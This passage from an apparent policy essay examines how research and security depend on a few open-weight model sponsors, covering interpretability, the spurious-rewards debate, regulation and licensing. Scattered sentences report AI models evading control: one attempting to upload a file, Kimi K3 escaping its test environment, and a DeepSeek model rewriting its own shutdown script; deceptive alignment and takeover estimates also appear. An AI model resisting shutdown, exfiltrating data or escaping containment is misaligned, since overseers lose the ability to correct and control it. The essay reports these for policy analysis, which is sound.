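Cohere found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next occasionally tried to upload a file. It did not need Alibaba's permission to run the test, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat it on the same weights. Much outside safety research works this way. Researchers look for faults in a model that a company has published, or use it to test a new safeguard. If the fourth premise is right about research, a sponsor that stops publishing weights limits what they can study.

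### What researchers can do with weights

A paid interface takes in text and returns text, which is enough to test how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Researchers who have the weights can also record the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a prompt. Some interpretability and alignment research needs this access, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Two models can give the same safe answer for different reasons, and their activations may be the only evidence of the difference.

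Researchers can also retrain the model however they like, even to make it dangerous. Some developers, for example, have tried to remove hazardous knowledge so thoroughly that further training cannot restore it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that when other researchers attacked the best of these methods, they withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but only on the company's servers and under its rules. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers and models of all kinds, found that scientists customised open models in 40% of cases and closed ones in 18%.

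The third advantage of open weights is that the model stays the same. Dong and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be reproduced in full, partly because OpenAI had retired some versions. A stored copy of the weights solves that problem only if the paper identifies the exact file. In Dong and colleagues' sample, 19% of the mentions of open-weight models did not give even the number of parameters.

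Closed services may also refuse requests that some safety researchers need to make. Companies filter questions about biological and chemical hazards, for instance, and these filters can block a biosecurity researcher as easily as an attacker. A researcher who runs an open-weight model can leave such filters off.

Researchers can learn little from weights alone about how training shaped a model. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes research that also needed training data or checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins, for example, used the training data of Ai2's OLMo models to examine demographic bias in clinical applications. They could not have done the same with Llama or Qwen, whose sponsors keep that data private.

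### Which models researchers use

*Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (The Deep View, 2026) summarises WIRED's January 2026 analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Llama was important to more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and more than 60 papers with American authors used Qwen. So research in each country depended to some extent on a company in the other.

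Nvidia's *How Open Models Are Driving AI Research* (2026) reports that 145 papers accepted at ICML, another major conference, cite the company's Nemotron models and datasets as a foundation for new research. This number probably overstates how many papers depend on the models, because it includes citations of datasets and authors often cite models they have not used.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* deals with the second problem by separating use from mention. It starts from the full text of 21 million papers, of which 220,844 named a language model. About a quarter of those only mentioned the model or used it for minor tasks such as editing. The study divides the rest into papers that used one model family and papers that used several. Researchers who use one family have usually picked it as a tool, while those who use several are often comparing them.

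| Model family | Papers using one family, January–June 2026 | Papers using several families, same period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Among papers that relied on a single open-weight family, half used Qwen and nearly a fifth used Llama. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is about 0.3, roughly what three equal suppliers would produce. Research is still quite concentrated, though somewhat less so than the making of new derivatives.

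Dong and colleagues found a different ranking in the language-processing papers they studied. Of the 22,883 that used an open-weight model, 15,126 used one of Meta's and 8,788 used one of Alibaba's. The ranking probably differs mainly because their totals cover several years, including the period when Llama led.

Global averages also hide a large difference between countries. After adjusting for field and date, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no apparent link to China. The papers with no apparent link were slightly more likely than the Chinese-affiliated ones to use an open-weight model from outside China (18.5%).

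None of these counts separates safety research from other work, so they are only a rough guide to what safety researchers use. The popularity of GPT suggests that a lot of research doesn't need access to weights. But people who study a model's internals or retrain it without restrictions do need that access, so they probably depend on open weights more than the averages imply.

### Interpretability tools and the models they fit

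A single number in a model's activations rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

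features = ReLU(W₁ × activations + b₁)

rebuilt activations = W₂ × features + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables of numbers W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ so that the rebuilt activations closely match the originals and only a few features are active at once. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature. One feature might respond to German and another to requests for help with a crime.

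An autoencoder works only for the model and layer whose activations it was trained on. Two models may have activations of the same length, but because they were trained separately, the hundredth number in one does not correspond to the hundredth in the other. Anyone who moves to a new model family has to train new autoencoders and interpret their features again.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examines why models refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages. They trained 32 autoencoders for Llama, one for each layer, and another 28 for Qwen. They trained none for Gemma's 42 layers because Google had already published a full set, called Gemma Scope.

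A team of two trained 60 autoencoders by following a published recipe, which suggests that switching to another model of seven or eight billion parameters is inconvenient but feasible. Switching to a model the size of Muse Spark Open would be far harder. Gemma Scope makes Google's models more convenient to study than their rivals, but researchers who choose them then depend on Google for both the next Gemma and the next set of autoencoders.

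Studying only the most convenient model could easily have distorted this result. In Llama and Qwen, the features that predicted harmful answers overlapped with those that identified the prompt's language, mostly in the later layers, so switching off a safety feature could also change the language the model replied in. In Gemma, the two sets of features were largely separate. Someone who had studied only Gemma, the model with ready-made tools, would have had little reason to expect the overlap.

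Upadhyaya and Sikdar also report that the signal for harm usually peaks in an earlier layer than the signal for harmlessness in Llama and Qwen, and in a later one in Gemma. That difference is less convincing because it held in five of eight languages for both Llama and Gemma, which could be chance.

### Random rewards that worked on Qwen

Research on mathematical reasoning offers the clearest warning about relying on one sponsor's model. Developers often improve reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. By 2025 many academic groups were testing variations of this method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

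In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training a model with bad rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B five times on the same problems, changing only the rule for giving a reward, and then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, the model had solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
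|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards were random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones. The training method, GRPO, makes this especially odd. It samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each one against the rest:

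advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives four answers and the random rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. Over thousands of problems, these random changes should roughly cancel out.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, but not reliably when rewarded at random. The four Llama models and two OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse unless the rewards carried real information.

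One cause seems to be a habit that Qwen2.5-Math acquired in pre-training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9% of those problems right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. The researchers got much of the benefit without training by making each answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. This raised the model's score by 15 points but cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

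Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits how much a training step can change the probability of each token. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 50% can move only between 40% and 60%. For a token at 85%, the upper bound would be 102%, which is above any possible probability, so the limit never restricts its increases. Overall, the model does more of what it already tended to do. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the consistent gain disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

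Shao and colleagues also reran two published training methods that other groups had tested mainly on Qwen. Both again worked well on Qwen models but often produced no gains on Llama or OLMo. They recommend testing new methods on several model families, and the version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML in 2026 suggests using random rewards as a routine control.

### How other researchers explained the result

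Some critics thought the gains were smaller than they looked. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most had reported starting scores well below what Alibaba or independent testers had measured. A model can score badly at first only because it formats its answers unexpectedly, and training may then fix the format without improving the mathematics. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the paper, estimates that a fair starting score would reduce every gain by about 15 points. Rewarding correct answers would then add about 15 points, rewarding wrong answers 10, random rewards 5, and rewarding the box nothing.

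In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original researchers similarly found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over Alibaba's default prompt.

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems from May 2025, both rates were zero. They then trained Qwen on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated, so it could not have memorised them. Only correct rewards helped consistently. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance. This is strong evidence that memorised answers account for much of the original gain.

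Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that random rewards also helped Llama and QwQ models, and argue that the limit on token probabilities does not teach the model anything. The QwQ result adds less than it seems to, because Alibaba makes that family too and employs one of the paper's authors. The Llama result is more important because it conflicts with Shao and colleagues' findings. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and others in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

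*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to settle the matter by examining the model's internals. It traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. This analysis would have been impossible through a paid interface, which does not expose those layers.

Although the cause is disputed, a group that works only with Qwen2.5-Math cannot tell a good training method from a quirk of Alibaba's pre-training. Even the argument that the effect is general depends on tests of other model families. Safety research has the same weakness, because a method that makes Qwen more honest in tests may only be strengthening a tendency that Llama doesn't have.

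Because Qwen's training data is not public, Wu and colleagues had to infer what the model had memorised from how it completed half-finished problems. Researchers can search OLMo's training data directly. According to Ai2, a group that included Arb Research used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.

Half the papers in Dong and colleagues' open-weight sample evaluated three or more models. But models from one sponsor may share the same quirk, as the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math did, so sound testing depends on several sponsors continuing to publish weights. Having many groups work on one popular model did help in this case, because they could rerun each other's experiments on the same weights. This is partly why critics answered Shao and colleagues so quickly.

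### What research would lose if a sponsor withdrew

If Alibaba never published another model, researchers could still repeat all of these experiments on Qwen2.5-Math. The scientific record therefore suffers much less when an open-weight sponsor stops releasing models than when a company retires a closed model.

The results would become less relevant to current AI, however. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracked 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them and found that scientists now use each model for less time. Some research already lags well behind current models. For example, all three models in Upadhyaya and Sikdar's 2026 study date from 2024.

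Old weights are good enough for developing a method, such as a better way to train sparse autoencoders, but they are much less useful for finding out how the newest models behave. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 would be unlikely to escape from its test environment, as Kimi K3 did. Researchers who want to study what happens inside a model during such an escape need the weights of a model capable of it.

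The *Singapore Consensus* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. A six-month gap would grow to eighteen months in a year if every sponsor stopped publishing at once. If only the leading sponsor stopped, researchers would continue their work on the next-best open model. When Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, for example, researchers could still study Kimi K3.

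Few researchers work with the largest models. In Dong and colleagues' sample, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters. Use of larger models was also spread less evenly across institutions, probably because few universities can afford to run them. By 2026 the Gini coefficient was about 0.82 for models up to 10 billion parameters and 0.90 for those above 70 billion. So Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed directly affects a small number of well-equipped groups, though they may be the ones studying the most worrying behaviour. A decision to stop publishing its small models would affect far more researchers.

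### The move from Llama to Qwen

After Meta's Llama releases stopped in 2025, researchers increasingly used Qwen. Among papers that used several model families, the share using Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in the first half of 2026. Among papers that used just one family, Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's reached 22.0%. Research with language models did not slow down. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* counts about 45,000 papers in the first half of 2026, more than a quarter of all those since the start of 2023.

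This is good evidence that research as a whole can continue after losing a leading sponsor. It is weaker evidence that individual researchers can switch easily, because newcomers may account for much of the change, as they may in the download counts. Many researchers stayed with Llama, or at least kept it for comparison, and nearly 12,000 multi-family papers used it in the first half of 2026. Groups with autoencoders and years of findings for one family had the most reason to stay, but the counts do not measure how many did.

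Qwen was also practical to adopt because it already came in many sizes, was good at mathematics and code, and had permissive licences for most of its models. A researcher could replace an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a Qwen model of about the same size and run it on the same hardware. Research still depended on companies after the change, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* describes scientific dependence as "being distributed rather than dissolved".

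If Alibaba withdrew next, Google's Gemma would be the obvious replacement for interpretability work, and OpenAI and Meta also have fairly small open models. Researchers in China might find the move harder, because they use Chinese models much more and DeepSeek's main models are too large for most university computers. If all these companies stopped around the same time, fully open families such as OLMo would be the main source of new weights. Researchers could learn a great deal from OLMo, including things they can't learn from Qwen, but they would not have discovered the odd effect of random rewards with it, because the OLMo models in that experiment did not show the effect.

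## Whether having few sponsors makes open models safer

When a sponsor stops publishing, researchers can move to another company's models, but so can attackers. Some people still see an advantage in having few sponsors, because each one is a chokepoint where somebody can stop a dangerous model before it spreads. They argue that large companies can afford thorough testing, have reputations to lose, and are easy for governments to reach, and that a decision not to publish prevents misuse that nobody could undo later.

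### Testing and reputation

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a release policy that few small groups could afford to copy. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

- A model that is weaker than the best open one in an area can go out under standard procedures.
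- A model that matches the best open one needs further risk analysis, tests without the filters on DeepSeek's servers, and approval from an ethics committee.
- A model that matches the best closed ones can have open weights only if DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin.

Concern for its reputation may have influenced DeepSeek's policy. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters, and in 12% with them. DeepSeek probably didn't draft the whole policy in a week, but a famous sponsor, unlike an anonymous uploader, can expect this kind of attention.

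However, a company that reviews the safety of its own models also wants to release strong ones before its rivals do. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the members of DeepSeek's committee come from its own management, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited only when necessary. DeepSeek also hasn't promised to publish its full analyses. Liu doubts that companies will always keep their safety promises when safety conflicts with revenue. Having money doesn't guarantee testing either. Alibaba and DeepSeek could both have afforded to publish evaluations like OpenAI's for gpt-oss in 2025, but neither did.

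### Which governments can reach the sponsors

Artzi (2026) suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that regulation and certification could be simpler with a stable group of large companies, and that people harmed by a model would have somebody to hold liable. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.

China has already used this advantage. Its Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights (2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). One possible reason it hasn't is that Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, so officials may expect new dangers to appear in American models first.

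Most of the leading sponsors are in China. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight systems. That is few enough for the Chinese government to supervise, but US and EU regulators have little power over a foreign company that gives its model weights away.

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GLM-5's pre-training, at roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴, would fall just short, although the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Özcan and colleagues explain that the voluntary code for complying with the Act focuses on safeguards before release and warnings to later users, because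 developers can hardly monitor open weights after release.

These duties rarely apply to people who modify models. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a modifier generally counts as the developer of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original. The $42,000 update in the earlier example used one thirtieth. Cursor's Composer 2 would probably exceed the threshold, but very few other derivatives would. A hospital that uses a derivative for a high-risk purpose has separate duties under the Act, whoever made the model, and according to ChinaTechNews, such users may have to do their own safety tests.

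American federal law requires much less. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights and withdrew the rule before it took effect. *The open weight paradox* adds that courts treat computer code as protected speech, so a ban on publishing weights would face a difficult constitutional test. The government's review process for new models is voluntary, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the process excludes open models.

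California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, whether their models are open or closed. But the requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly everyone who makes derivatives of open models.

China's main generative AI rules, issued in 2023, cover services for the Chinese public and deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. A company that fine-tunes Qwen and runs a public chatbot in China is responsible for that service, even though Alibaba trained the base model. Someone who only uploads the modified weights seems to have no comparable duty. Chinese legal scholars have proposed unrestricted release for ordinary models, security reviews for the most advanced, and little or no release for those that affect national security, but this had not been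 adopted as of August 2026.

So the law mostly applies to the companies that train base models, and it would be harder to enforce if there were hundreds of them. It largely does not cover the removal of a model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing them from one of Zhipu's recent models costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

### The American proposal to ban Chinese models

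Since the US government could not control the Chinese sponsors, some officials wanted to restrict their American users. In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, they debated options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese firms, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times.

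Officials had drafted similar measures a year earlier. One would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked those drafts, but some of those opponents had since left the government.

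The new proposal also failed, at least for now. After an outcry from technology companies, the White House turned to promoting American models instead. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any company for distilling American models, though *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower restrictions on what government bodies may buy.

Banning the use of a model would have been a poor substitute for controlling its release. The House committee, which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee, warns that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A ban on cloud hosting would have worked better against K3, which few organisations can run themselves, than against a small Qwen model that runs on a laptop. Would-be attackers would also have been less likely than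 most companies to obey a ban.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, while officials were still debating the ban, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restricting open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more people can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

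That last argument is a weaker defence of the present open ecosystem than it looks, because so many derivatives are built on Qwen that an open model can also be a single point of failure. Users can inspect the weights, which helps, but publishing weights doesn't by itself create more suppliers.

Anthropic replied a few days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He worried about the capable ones because nobody can withdraw them, monitor their use or easily keep safeguards on them. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. To be effective, the testing would have to be global and need China's agreement.

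The sharpest disagreement is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more, and gave biology as an example. A capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Software maintainers, however, can sometimes fix a flaw within days, as Valkey's did. The letter's claim may therefore hold for software but not for biology, in which case a single rule for all dangerous capabilities would be a mistake.

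Nearly everyone in this argument had money at stake. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Replit, which builds its service on other companies' models, said Chinese competition could put pressure on prices (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds. Anthropic sells closed models, and critics of its warnings say strict rules would protect the largest companies from competition.

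OpenAI fits this pattern less well. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI signed the letter within days. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared the government would interfere more in which models companies may offer.

The most credible statements are probably those that went against a company's interests. Anthropic opposed a ban that would have removed some of its cheapest competitors, and the signatories admitted that nobody can withdraw a bad release.

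### How Hugging Face used an open model in its defence

The letter's argument about defenders had a recent example. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its own systems and asked leading closed models to analyse the attacker's activity. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

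Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using a model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. The disclosure advises other defenders to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, took the case as proof that safety filters on American models harm defenders, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed providers could solve part of the problem by verifying security teams' identities in advance and giving them access with fewer filters. But that wouldn't keep the data in-house, and a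 small company might not get approval in time.

The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from having at least one strong open model. It is weaker evidence that they need many sponsors, since one model was enough. But that model came from Zhipu, a Chinese company already on an American trade blacklist. If the US government had banned such models, or if Zhipu had kept its weights private, Hugging Face would have needed a model from another sponsor.

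### Deaths from misuse against benefits to research

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* weighs these costs and benefits most explicitly. The essay, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly because of a small chance of a terrible pandemic.

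Covid-19 killed about 30 million people, and the essay puts the added chance of a similar pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. It estimates 100,000 expected deaths a year. A 0.1% chance would give only 30,000, so the estimate must assume a higher chance or the possibility of something worse than Covid. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, more than the essay expects open release to add to the economy.

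The essay still concludes that release would probably do more good than harm. Open weights help outside researchers work on keeping AI systems under human control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The essay estimates a 30% chance of an AI takeover and puts expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those numbers, a year of open release would save as many lives as it took if it reduced expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

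This makes the conclusion fragile, because nobody can measure an effect that small and it could easily be in the opposite direction. The essay accepts that open weights may also help outsiders make AI more capable, and if that increased expected deaths by one part in 16,000, the total harm would double. So the essay advises people worried about a takeover not to campaign against releasing such models, but it doesn't advocate releasing them.

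A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the full-size DeepSeek models and worked mostly with smaller ones. Dong and colleagues similarly found that few researchers work with the largest models. If researchers mostly use smaller models, a sponsor could keep its largest model closed and preserve most of the benefit to research. According to the essay, the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

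The paper also predicts that open release will become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Open models have become much stronger since 2025, so its approval of the models of that time does not automatically apply to the best ones now.

### If the strictest sponsor stops releasing

Suppose sponsor A tests its models more strictly than anyone else and has 70 of every 100 users. It stops publishing new weights, and all 70 users move to sponsor B, whose model is the next best. The effect on risk is roughly:

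change in risk = extra accidents + lost defence − attacks prevented

Harm from accidents depends on which models ordinary users run. If the expected harm is 0.1 units per user with A's model and 0.3 with B's, moving 70 users from A's to B's adds 70 × 0.2 = 14 units. Suppose also that defenders find B's model less useful, which adds 6 units of harm.

Attackers choose whichever available model helps them most. If A's next model would have been that model, its absence prevents some attacks. If B's model is at least as useful to them, A's departure prevents none. With more invented numbers, that gives three cases:

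| A's next model, for an attacker | Extra accidents | Lost defence | Attacks prevented | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much more useful than B's | 14 | 6 | 30 | −10 |
| Somewhat more useful | 14 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| No more useful | 14 | 6 | 0 | +20 |

If B's model were as safe as A's and as useful to defenders, the first two drawbacks would disappear. Risk would then fall in the first two cases and stay the same in the third. Risk would also rise less if many users kept using A's old weights, at least until those became outdated.

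Strict standards make the third case more likely, because a sponsor that removes dangerous material makes its model less attractive to attackers. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's hacking test. An attacker choosing by that score alone would already have picked DeepSeek's model, so keeping K3.1 Pro closed would have achieved little.

The first case is more likely if A stops because its tests found a model much more dangerous than any public one. Even then, A could withhold that model and keep publishing safer ones, which would prevent the same attacks without sending its users to B. A sponsor that stops publishing for commercial reasons, rather than because of such a finding, is more likely to leave users worse off without hindering attackers.

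Any benefit also lasts only until another sponsor catches up. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. One case fits that estimate. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. About five months later, according to the House committee, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks at a comparable level.

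A five-month delay is long enough to fix a lot of software, but R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the real delay was only weeks, because two security firms soon got comparable results by running older open models against the same programs. However, the firms knew that Mythos had found flaws in those programs. This may have made their search easier, and an attacker would not always have such a hint.

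B might also change its behaviour after A leaves. With more users, it would have more money for testing and more to lose from a scandal, but it would no longer have a stricter competitor to match. DeepSeek requires extra analysis when a model reaches the level of the strongest open model. If B followed the same policy, more of its new models would need the committee's approval after A left, because that level would stop rising, at least until another sponsor passed it.

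## Ways to reduce dependence on a single sponsor

Suppose Alibaba, the largest sponsor by downloads and derivatives, announces today that it will publish no more Qwen models. Users could limit the damage by preparing in advance, but the right preparation depends on what they expect to lose. People have tried or proposed five arrangements, and only the most expensive one, paying somebody else to train models, addresses all four of the likely failures:

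| Arrangement | Changed licence | Missing successor | Unpatched fault | Lost research platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral foundation | Prevents it for shared software | No help | Fixes software, not weights | Keeps research tools running |
| Standard permissive licence | Protects released versions | No help | Lets others publish a fix | Keeps old models usable |
| Published data, code and checkpoints | No help alone | Makes one possible if someone pays | Helps find and remove the cause | Strong help |
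| Public or pooled funding | Offers an alternative | Supplies one, usually weaker | Covers only the funded model | Strong help |
| Advance commitments | Give warning | Give warning | Cover the promised period | Give warning |

### What a foundation can govern

Foundations already host much of the software around models. The PyTorch Foundation hosts PyTorch, vLLM and now Safetensors, a common file format for weights. A sister body, the Agentic AI Foundation, hosts protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other. In November 2026, Nvidia gave OpenShell, its software for running AI agents, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (Kelly, 2026, *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia*). Nvidia describes OpenShell as security infrastructure for agents. Shared tools like this could help operators contain faults such as the attempted upload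 by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Nvidia gave away OpenShell but kept its Nemotron models. Even if one company still pays for training, a foundation could own a model family's name, maintain a common set of safety tests, keep a verified archive of the weights, and pass reports of faults to the makers of derivatives. The staff and storage for this work would cost very little compared with training. But the foundation could not make the company pay for another training run. Linkerd's users had a similar problem because a foundation owned the project but one company employed all its maintainers.

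A neutral archive would be more useful now than it was a year ago. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November call with analysts. The main host of open weights would then belong to a company that publishes its own models. A second archive under different ownership would be an inexpensive safeguard, even though Nvidia says it wants to expand the platform and make AI more open, and as a chip seller has an obvious interest in keeping popular models available.

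If Alibaba left, there would be no new Qwen models, but foundation projects such as vLLM would still run the existing ones, and an archive would protect users against deletion. Somebody could also warn the makers of derivatives about new faults, which nobody can do reliably now.

### A licence that stays with the release

Users need to know that a sponsor cannot take back the rights to a version they already have. Apache 2.0 states that its grants are irrevocable. But it was written for software, and a model release can also include weights and data, which may fall under different laws.

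The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law to use a model and its data, documentation and software without restriction. Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for review on the foundation's behalf in August 2026 (Dolan, 2026, *For Approval*). Anyone who passes the material on must include the licence and any notices of origin. The licence puts no conditions on the model's output, so it does not stop anyone from training a new model on that output. Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open, by contrast, extend to the model's output.

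OpenMDW-1.1 does not contain the word "irrevocable". Users lose their rights if they sue anyone for patent or copyright infringement by the released material, unless the other side sued them first. Dolan told the reviewers that the licence can end only in this way and that each release is a separate agreement. A released model also keeps the licence text it shipped with, so a later version of OpenMDW would not change its terms.

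The licence makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the material, which is impossible if the sponsor hasn't disclosed its training data. In *For Approval*, the lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) warned that a sponsor facing a lawsuit could treat this as a duty, declare that a user had broken it, and end the licence. The user might lose an entire business. Dolan replied that the paragraph is only about who bears the risk and offered to explain this in the licence's published guidance. That would help, but the sponsor grants the licence, not the Linux Foundation, and a sponsor in trouble could argue for a different reading in court, so Chestek's suggested change of wording would be safer.

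Reviewers also disagreed about the copyright clause. Richard Fontana, in *For Approval*, imagined a programmer who finds that a model reproduces their code. Under version 1.1, a programmer who sued the provider would lose the right to use the model and perhaps related software. Fontana, who works at Red Hat, could think of no approved licence with a similar clause. Dolan later found one, the little-known OCLC Research Public License 2.0, and argued that someone who calls a model unlawful in court should not keep using it under the licence. By early September the discussion had more than 90 messages, and RedMonk thought the objections might cause the application to fail.

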